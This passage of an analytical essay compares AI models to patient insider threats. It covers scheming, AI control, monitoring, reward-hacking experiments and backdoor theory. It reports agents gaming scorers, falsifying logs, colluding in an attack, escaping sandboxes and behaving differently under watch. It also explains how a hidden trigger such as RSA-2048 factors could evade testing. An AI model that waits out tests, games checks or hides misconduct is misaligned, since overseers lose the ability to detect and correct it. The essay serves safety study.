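Such rules can also damage trust, which Bunn and Sagan say organisations need to perform well. Staff may feel insulted if their employer no longer lets them work alone. A rule for everyone is easier to accept than one aimed at a suspected group, such as the proposal to move Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards.

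Employees tend to ignore rules that seem senseless, and one security expert estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. Managers may bend even sensible rules to meet a deadline. An approver who has to sign 200 routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, and may then approve a fraudulent one.

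## Whether AI models could act like patient insiders

A bank that requires two approvals for a large transfer assumes that the treasurer and the approver are different people with different loyalties. If AI models did both jobs, they might be copies of the same model. The danger depends partly on whether a model, like a planted guard, could behave well for a long time in order to do harm once.

### What patience would require of a model

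A patient model would need a goal that outlasts its current task. Suppose a model handles a company's expense claims and aims only for a good score on the current claim. It might cheat on that claim, but it has no reason to process a thousand claims honestly to get a bigger opportunity to cheat later.

The model would also need a reason to expect a bigger opportunity later. For example, the company might give more access to models that have proved reliable. As with a person, waiting makes most sense if the model's access is secure, it can act only once, and a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest.

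A patient model would have to tell real opportunities from tests. A developer can build a fake payment system that looks real to the model, and a model that steals from it gains nothing and reveals that it is willing to steal. A model that treats every opportunity as a test will miss the real ones.

Meanwhile, every copy of the model would have to behave well consistently. If the model handled a million tasks a day and misbehaved on one in 10,000, its developer would have 100 incidents a day to notice.

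A model that runs as many copies can also be patient without any single copy having to wait. A guard may wait years for a full strongroom. If one task in a million offers a model something comparable, and its copies handle ten million tasks a day, such a task comes up about ten times a day. Each copy only has to pass up small gains and leave the large one to whichever copy meets it. A copy needs no memory or long life to do this, but it has to care about a gain that a different copy will get.

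### Carlsmith's arguments about lasting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether ordinary training could produce a model with such a goal. It uses "schemer" narrowly, to mean a model that performs well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. A schemer has to understand how its developer trains it and care about what happens after the "episode", roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well.

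His main reason for concern is that many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, then a model with almost any large-scale goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has a reason to do well in training. Far fewer goals would make a model behave well without aiming for power. Training might therefore produce a long-term goal by chance and then reinforce it because the model performs well. Or training might push a model towards such a goal because that is the easiest way to raise its score. Developers who want models that can carry out long projects may make long-term goals more likely.

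However, behaving well during training may not protect a model's goal. Training keeps adjusting the model even while it performs well, and those adjustments may change the goal. Human spies don't have this problem, because their employers can't alter their brains.

Scheming also takes extra reasoning. The model has to work out how today's task serves its distant aim and keep checking for a chance to defect. This may make it slightly worse at its work, and training selects for good work. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals. He thinks developers could increase the disadvantage, for instance by making real opportunities harder to distinguish from traps, and could reduce the risk by training on shorter tasks.

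He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He calls this a rough estimate. The chance of a betrayal is lower, because a schemer might never get a good opportunity or might fail to recognise one.

### A model that will soon be replaced

Even a model with a lasting goal might not find waiting worthwhile. Carlsmith imagines three generations of a model, trained a year apart, of which only the third will be able to escape human control. The first wants to produce an odd data structure and can preserve this goal by behaving well in training. But the first model will never escape, so preserving the goal helps little unless it can pass the goal on. While constantly monitored, it would have to influence how the developer trains the second model, and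 the second would have to do the same for the third. Otherwise the first model might as well pursue the data structure straight away, and training would then change its goal.

The argument fails if the developer's methods tend to give every generation similar goals. The first model might then behave well, and even help, for the sake of the third.

The threshold model of waiting similarly implies that an insider with a 90% chance of losing his access before next year should take the first payoff that comes, however small, even when payoffs double at each step.

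A model may get its best opportunities early, though. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any public release. These models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is very little time for a guard, who usually has to earn promotion before he gets near the vault, but a model doing ten million tasks a day would complete 420 million in that time.

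The model's goal also has to extend far enough into the future. If a model cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, it is, in Carlsmith's words, "not patient enough". A model at a less advanced company might foresee a general AI uprising and still expect to gain little from it, because many other AIs with different aims would be competing for power.

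Whether a model would wait for a chance to take over the world also depends on how ambitious its goal is. If it only needs to make at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen now, it gains almost nothing by holding out for a small chance of takeover. But a model trying to make as many paperclips as possible might accept very poor odds, because success would let it make so many more. Carlsmith thinks people who write about scheming sometimes assume the second kind of goal too readily.

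### Tests that models may recognise

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2025 on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), some models could underperform on purpose when researchers prompted them to, but AISI had no evidence yet that models did so spontaneously.

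A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report, found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), it also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

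Behaving differently under monitoring is part of what a patient insider needs, but a model could do this without any plan. Most drivers who slow down near speed cameras aren't planning a serious offence. A patient insider also has to recognise a real opportunity. If a model has learned to treat anything unusual as a test, it may treat a real chance to copy its own weights as a test too, because that would also be unusual.

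*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models, the most capable models of their time, can perform an action at very low chosen rates when researchers ask them to. This shows that the models are able to do so, but not that they are inclined to.

Researchers have also put models in simulated workplaces. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work with AI, describes an experiment in which a model received an insider tip about a lucrative share trade. The model made the trade although it knew the company disapproved of insider trading, and it consistently hid its real reasons from its manager. Pistillo and colleagues list other misconduct from research settings, including blackmail, sabotage and attempts by models to copy themselves elsewhere.

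These experiments can show that a model is willing to defect and to lie about it, but they are poor tests of patience because the researchers present the opportunity almost at once. The trading model acted on the first tip it got, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have passed up a small tip to keep its manager's trust for a larger one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about real misconduct comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents (models that work through tasks on their own) on hacking exercises. It had given some of them impossible exercises by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but while looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

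In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed what followed. They found that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

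Little of this behaviour looks patient. The agents began looking for ways to cheat soon after they started, and more than 50 of them were using the board within a few hours of its first message. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. A patient insider would not have taken such a risk for a passing score on an exercise.

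The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and some tried to falsify the record of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the scorer and never about fooling people.

One finding does point towards longer-lasting goals. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to gather information that would help the others cheat, so they were not working only for their own scores. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their "peers". This falls far short of a plan that lasts for months, but a short-lived model would need this kind of cooperation with other agents to carry out such a plan.

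The investigation covered only agents that had used the board at some point, so it excluded any agent that stayed away, whether out of honesty or to keep a clean record. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, in three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

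### Other incidents and the developers' own reports

AISI has seen similar behaviour in its own tests. One exercise was unsolvable because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. In August 2026 AISI reported a more serious incident, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. This happened in a small number of test runs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its security.

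In May 2026 METR published a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them, some made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The models may have done millions of tasks, so the count doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Like counts of known spies, it also includes only misconduct that someone noticed, so it would leave out a model still waiting for one rare occasion to act.

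Laws in California and New York now require the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide to this reporting, drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. They suggest that developers assess a model's motive from four kinds of evidence: tests that tempt it to misbehave, incidents of cheating, logs of other misconduct and studies of its internal workings.

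A patient model could leave the cheating and misconduct logs empty, and it would fail the temptation tests only if it mistook them for real opportunities. Only the study of its internal workings doesn't depend on the model doing something wrong. A report that found no cheating, no misconduct and no failed temptation tests would be reassuring about the kind of misconduct seen at OpenAI, but much less reassuring about a scheming model.

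### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently among other models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Most of the agents had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the test.

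The table gives results from several of the experiments. They differed in other ways too, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A team record that was still empty | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

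The high rate of cheating among agents with an empty record came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record but without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

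These agents weren't patient either. They cheated on ordinary programming problems, with little at stake, as soon as cheating seemed acceptable. The habit also disappeared more easily than a lasting goal would have. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

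But the experiments do show how a model can start to misbehave after someone has tested and deployed it. A few lines about what teammates had done changed the model's behavior, even though its weights stayed the same. An employer who had tested these agents one at a time would have expected about 7% of them to cheat.

The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in a real company.

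### What investigators can do with a model

A developer can put a model back in exactly the same situation thousands of times and change one detail, whereas nobody can find out what Beant Singh would have done on a different night. Vaid did this by showing agents the same cheat and changing only its label, which showed that the label mattered.

Developers can also stage temptations for AI models much more freely than investigators can for employees. *Control & Computer Security* is a conversation between Kelly (2025), who spent more than 20 years in the FBI, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Kelly explains that investigators would rarely run a sting on an employee without good grounds for suspicion, because stings are expensive and may entrap someone who would otherwise have stayed honest. An AI model has no constitutional rights. Shlegeris adds that a model does so much work that it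 resembles an employee who lives for a million years, so a developer could reasonably spend 1,000 person-years testing it.

Most of what a model does leaves a record. OpenAI gave the outside investigators over a thousand complete transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. No investigator has had a comparable record for Jia Tan. But about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries made by the agents, though all were small. Vaid points out that written reasoning can also leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour.

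Researchers can also look inside a model, which no employer can do with a guard. Vaid trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when a small open model had permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed, agents that had seen an accepted cheat scored 0.49. Those that had seen the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Detecting something like permission in a small model is also much easier than detecting an intention to wait in a large one.

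Finally, if a developer proves that one copy of a model is scheming, it has good reason to suspect all the other copies. The FBI, by contrast, learned very little about whether anyone else in the bureau was a spy when it caught Robert Hanssen.

Some of these advantages may shrink. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how testing before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident could become less effective as models improve.

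### What employers lose

Using copies of one model makes the worst case much worse, because all of them could be disloyal at once. Suppose a company employs 100 people, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal. On average, one of them will be. If the company instead uses 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being a scheming model, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none of the copies is disloyal and a 1% chance that all of them are.

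This affects two-person approval most. If one copy of a model were scheming, another copy would be too, so requiring the second copy's approval does not reduce the risk from scheming. The second copy may still catch other misconduct. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though many of the workers went on cheating.

Suspicion of a model is also harder to act on than suspicion of a person. Before the FBI arrested Hanssen, it moved him to a post without access to sensitive information. Shlegeris points out that a developer who suspects a model suspects an entire workforce at once, and can't easily dismiss everybody. Agencies have faced a similar problem when they suspected a whole department, but an agency can usually keep its other departments running.

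A model has no salary, pension or freedom to lose. An insider with nothing to lose does better by attempting a betrayal, even with a 99% chance of being caught. Martin and Mercer discuss deterrence for AI only as a way to discourage outsiders from tampering with a model. A model with a lasting goal might still count retraining as a loss, because retraining could change the goal. But if it expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon anyway, it has less to lose by acting now.

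AI models may also lack the familiar warning signs, such as quarrels with colleagues or anger at a demotion. Martin and Mercer remark that AI systems don't complain about their work-life balance or take out grievances on a manager. They note that practitioners still struggle to find reliable warning signs in people, whom psychologists have studied for over a century, and that it is even harder to know what to look for in a model. Small-scale cheating might predict worse behavior later, but nobody has yet shown that it does, and a patient model would avoid it.

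### Whether the comparison with insiders is a good one

Martin and Mercer think that much of what employers know about human insiders also applies to AI models. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". A model might be harmful before an organisation adopts it, like a planted agent, or become harmful afterwards because of new data, altered instructions or outside interference. They also warn that a model with a long record of accuracy could get away with one very damaging lie, as a trusted employee might.

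Some of their examples are weak, such as a small robot that persuaded twelve others to leave a Shanghai showroom by inviting them home. They themselves doubt that language models can intend to deceive, since models lack consciousness in the human sense. Their 2025 claim that AI systems generally don't interact with other AI systems is also out of date, because about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together a year later.

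Pistillo and colleagues go further, suggesting that models may currently pose a greater risk to national security than human staff do, because governments have programmes for detecting human insiders but none designed for models. The lack of programmes for models is a good reason to create them, but it does not show that models are as likely as people to defect.

Shlegeris (2025), in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, argues that AI models combine the hardest features of insider and outsider threats. A company can protect itself from millions of outside users by strictly limiting what its systems let them do. It has to give its engineers much wider access, but there are fewer of them, and it can dismiss or prosecute anyone it catches. AI models that do engineering work may need an engineer's access while being as numerous as outside users,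 though Shlegeris is unsure that they will need such wide access.

Several readers of the essay disputed that point. One thought that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from a model with no more than 20% of the access. Others expected companies to give different models narrow roles, as they already do with staff. Another reader replied that a single model with broad access would be cheaper and probably work better, so companies will be tempted to use one. How closely a model resembles an insider will therefore depend partly on how much access the company gives it.

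A more basic objection is that AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and has no intention to betray anyone. This is right about most of today's failures, which come from mistakes or from crude attempts to pass a test. But if a model reliably does good work when the stakes are low and does harm when they are high, the company will suffer the same loss whether or not the model has intentions in the human sense.

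The comparison is weakest on motives. Davis Lu lost responsibilities at work, Benjamin Bishop fell in love, and Leonid Smirnov's pay stopped covering his needs. The agents in OpenAI's tests were trying to pass an exercise they couldn't solve. So we can't estimate the proportion of models that might scheme from the proportion of staff who become spies, or from the ages, debts or quarrels of known traitors.

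## Estimating model behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions once in ten million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing this, but a model answering a billion queries a day would do it about 100 times. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound of up to 3 failures per 1,000 queries, which is three million a day at that volume.

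Running a billion test queries before every release would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from smaller tests. These methods work better for accidents, such as a refusal that occasionally fails, than for a model that is waiting for a particular occasion to misbehave.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so it might refuse 9,999 times and give harmful instructions once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This measure distinguishes a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance from a more benign one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Both will usually look safe in an ordinary test, which records only whether one answer was harmful.

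A tester can sometimes calculate this probability without seeing the harmful answer. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular sentence gives the chance that the model will write exactly that sentence, even if the chance is one in a billion. But many other sentences could contain the same instructions. To count those as well, the tester has to collect many answers to each query, which takes much more computation.

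Next, the tester measures how the risk of the worst query grows with the number of queries. The riskiest of 1,000 queries is usually riskier than the riskiest of 100. If the risk rises in a regular pattern, she can extend that pattern to estimate the risk for more queries than she could ever test. The figures in this table are invented.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one brings a harmful answer | Source |
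|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

As powers of ten, the two measured chances are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecasts assume that it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5, then about 3.4, then about 2.5.

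Jones and colleagues fit this pattern with a straight line. They turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. If ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches, the line is

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

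The slope, a, is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. In the invented example, a is about −8 and b about −27.9. To make a forecast, the tester enters a larger n and converts the resulting score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions, and the straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation probabilities should follow the Gumbel distribution, but the main support for their method is that it often worked.

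They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole period of use, which can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, mainly tested the company's own Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be.

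The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

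Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to defection. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, such as to act as a medical assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points respectively in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one. A model with real work and real access may also behave differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

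The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Using a test of 1,000 queries to forecast behaviour over a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the same line could be extended that far, but checking this would take the billions of queries that the method is meant to avoid. It would be more cautious to keep updating the forecast after release and check whether real queries still fit the line.

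*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes another kind of extrapolation. The tester measures failures in altered versions of the model that fail often, then uses the results to estimate how often the original fails. This also relies on a regular pattern that, according to the article, may not hold elsewhere.

### Searching for the inputs that cause a rare output

A tester can also search for the rare event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began the study of low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate the chance of an output too rare to appear in a random sample, given a model and an exact description of how its inputs are drawn. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token.

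One way to estimate how often a model produces a rare output is importance sampling, in which a tester searches for inputs that produce the output and then corrects for how much more often she drew them than they would normally come up. Suppose she draws suspicious inputs 10,000 times as often as normal, and 5% of her draws produce the output. She counts each of these as 1/10,000 of a case, so her estimate is 5 in a million. The correction is exact if she knows how likely each input was originally. But if her search misses every input that produces the output, her estimate is zero.

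The other approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts, with everything that directly affects the rare token in the first part and the rest in the second. She combines the first part from one input with the second part from another and checks which combinations would produce the token. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so she can estimate the probability of a much rarer event without finding an input that causes it. This method treats the two parts as independent, so the estimate may be wrong if they tend to vary together.

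Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat plain random sampling, and that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from activations. They tested transformers, the usual design for language models, with one, two and four layers. These are tiny compared with the models companies use.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. A developer might take a raw estimate of zero as a sign of safety.

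Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses activations, but it estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. If 10% of the cases reaching each of six stages pass it, the final event has a probability of one in a million, yet the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%. When guessing too high and too low were penalised equally, their method did better than the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When guessing too low was penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that bias.

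### How the rate depends on the prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of stages to commercial models, which outsiders can query but can't look inside. Their program, RareTrap, builds random prompts from the vocabulary of a small second model and sends them to the model under test. In the main experiments, they looked for answers that waste computing power, either by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost endlessly.

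With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 3,706 tokens. RareTrap varied the prompts that had produced them, keeping only variations whose answers were still at least that long. About 13% of the variations it kept led to answers of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 13% of 10%, or about 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, RareTrap needed four stages and 3,700 runs to reach an estimate of about 1 in 3,000. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap agreed with plain sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

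The estimates depended heavily on the choice of prompts. The table shows the estimated chance that each of four models gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. One set of prompts came from the tested model's own vocabulary, and the other came from the vocabulary of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model tested | Prompts from its own vocabulary | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
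| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Nemotron Nano looks nearly 60 times as likely to run on with one set of prompts as with the other. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour will happen in real use. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With the prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the ten open models.

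This matters even more for a patient insider. If a model would steal only when it handles an unguarded transfer of ten million pounds, its measured rate of theft depends almost entirely on how many such transfers the tester includes in the test.

RareTrap also needs behaviour that comes in degrees. To find a prompt that produces a 20,000-token answer, for example, the program can vary prompts that produced 8,000 tokens. But if a model handles every small payment honestly and would steal only a large one, there are no small thefts to guide the search.

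### A billion answers from a small model

Developers may also want examples of rare behaviour, to see what it looks like and what triggers it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods produce such examples. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answer each of 20 prompts from real users 50 million times. They then searched the billion answers for seven features that software can easily recognise, such as profanity, Chinese characters or a mention of goblins. This gave them 21 tasks, each targeting a behaviour that appears in between one in ten and one in 100,000 answers.

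The researchers had enough genuine examples to check whether a method produced the kind of rare answer that the model really gives. The simplest method, telling the model to misbehave, produces plenty of misbehaviour, but often the wrong kind. For example, when a user asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model very occasionally swore while explaining the phrase. With a system prompt chosen to make it swear, it insulted the user instead.

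No method both used little compute and stayed faithful to the model's natural behaviour. The low-compute methods, such as writing a special prompt, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training a copy on genuine rare answers kept improving and matched them after about a million runs, but someone first had to find those answers by brute force. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviours, one of which was encouraging a user to commit suicide. The low-compute methods also did badly on two much larger models.

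These results suggest caution about experiments in which researchers instruct a model to scheme. A model that schemes without being told to may behave quite differently, and a monitor that catches instructed scheming may miss it.

The same difficulty affects estimates of risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that most safety tests look for dangerous inputs and ignore the randomness in a model's outputs. They use altered versions of a model to find rare harmful answers, then correct for the alteration with importance sampling. Xun and colleagues found that such estimates are more accurate when the altered version's misbehaviour is closer to the original's.

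### Triggers that never appear in tests

Extrapolation works if the worst query in a billion is a more extreme version of the worst in a thousand. This is plausible for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), because some are better worded than others and a large enough collection will include some very good ones.

The assumption that rare behaviour follows the trend seen in tests is not plausible for a hidden trigger. Suppose a model sabotages its work only when it reads a certain phrase, and none of the test queries contains it. The ten riskiest test queries would then show only the model's ordinary slips, and the line through them would forecast more ordinary slips. An honest model that makes the same slips would get the same forecast. As with the patient insider who passes 500 audits, the result gives the developer no reason to change its mind about the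 model. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when the sources differ.

The calculation would help catch a model that defected at random. If the model stole in one of every million identical situations, a tester who could read its token probabilities might see that small probability without waiting for a theft. But a model that reasons before it acts could decide to steal while reasoning, and the tester would then have to add up the probabilities over a huge number of possible lines of thought.

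*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write a false date into the prompt, but a careful model might require more evidence, such as recent news or software created after its training. Faking all of this would be difficult, though probably not impossible.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, proposed a trigger that testers could not fake. In his example, quoted in a discussion of *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a model behaves badly only when it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but finding them was far beyond any computer when he wrote. Even testers who understood the model perfectly could not make it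 misbehave. If someone later factored the number and published the result, the model would start to misbehave in use.

An accurate estimate of the probability of misbehaviour would not help here. A random input has practically no chance of containing the two primes, so the estimate would be close to zero for any set of inputs that testers could write, and a developer who saw it would release the model.

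One reader suggested letting testers edit the model's internals to change "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm" into "do harm". Others replied that the model's implementation of the rule could be too tangled for anyone to find. The test might also wrongly flag a harmless model that had merely learned to predict how a hostile one would behave. According to the article, overseers can also use the prime factors of RSA-2048 in tests once they are public. But that helps only if the model has not already done its damage.

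Christiano's example is deliberately artificial. A model could avoid being caught in a test by looking for anything that is common in the real world and hard to imitate, such as a long, consistent history of dealings with a real company.

### Estimating a risk without an example

This problem is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in activations. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC looks for methods that don't depend on trying particular inputs. Wu and Hilton illustrate why this might be possible with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, so if a model misbehaved only on such inputs, importance sampling would find none and estimate the risk as zero. But someone who understood that the function spreads its results evenly could calculate the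 risk as one in 2²⁵⁶.

That figure is far too small to matter, but the same reasoning would apply to a trigger that needed only 40 particular bits, which would turn up about once in a trillion inputs. It is difficult to get a similar understanding of a language model, which nobody designed piece by piece. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for an algorithm that works from an explanation of the network, though the explanation may be as large as the network and no human may be able to understand it. Even then, ARC hopes only to match the accuracy of sampling in the general case. On the small models that Wu and Hilton tested, methods based on activations have so far done worse than methods that search for inputs.

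### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a change that makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks small details of its input for a valid signature, and changes its answer if there is one. The attacker can sign any input by adjusting it slightly. A tester without the key can't find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, because that would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that the signatures are secure and that the tester has limited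 computing power and can only run the model. Someone who could read the model's workings might see the part that checks signatures.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. The attacker secretly tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the resulting network looks just like one that was trained honestly. This proof is narrower, covering certain simple networks but not large language models. It also assumes that a particular mathematical problem is too hard for any practical computer to solve.

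Both proofs also assume a malicious human trainer who knows cryptography. They don't show that a model could develop such a trigger by itself in ordinary training. To hide a goal from all inspection, a model would probably need more control over its own weights than any model is known to have. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes the comparison between backdoors and scheming models as a worst-case assumption about training. If defenders can find a trigger that a clever attacker has hidden, they should also be able to find one that arose by accident.

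### Models built with hidden triggers

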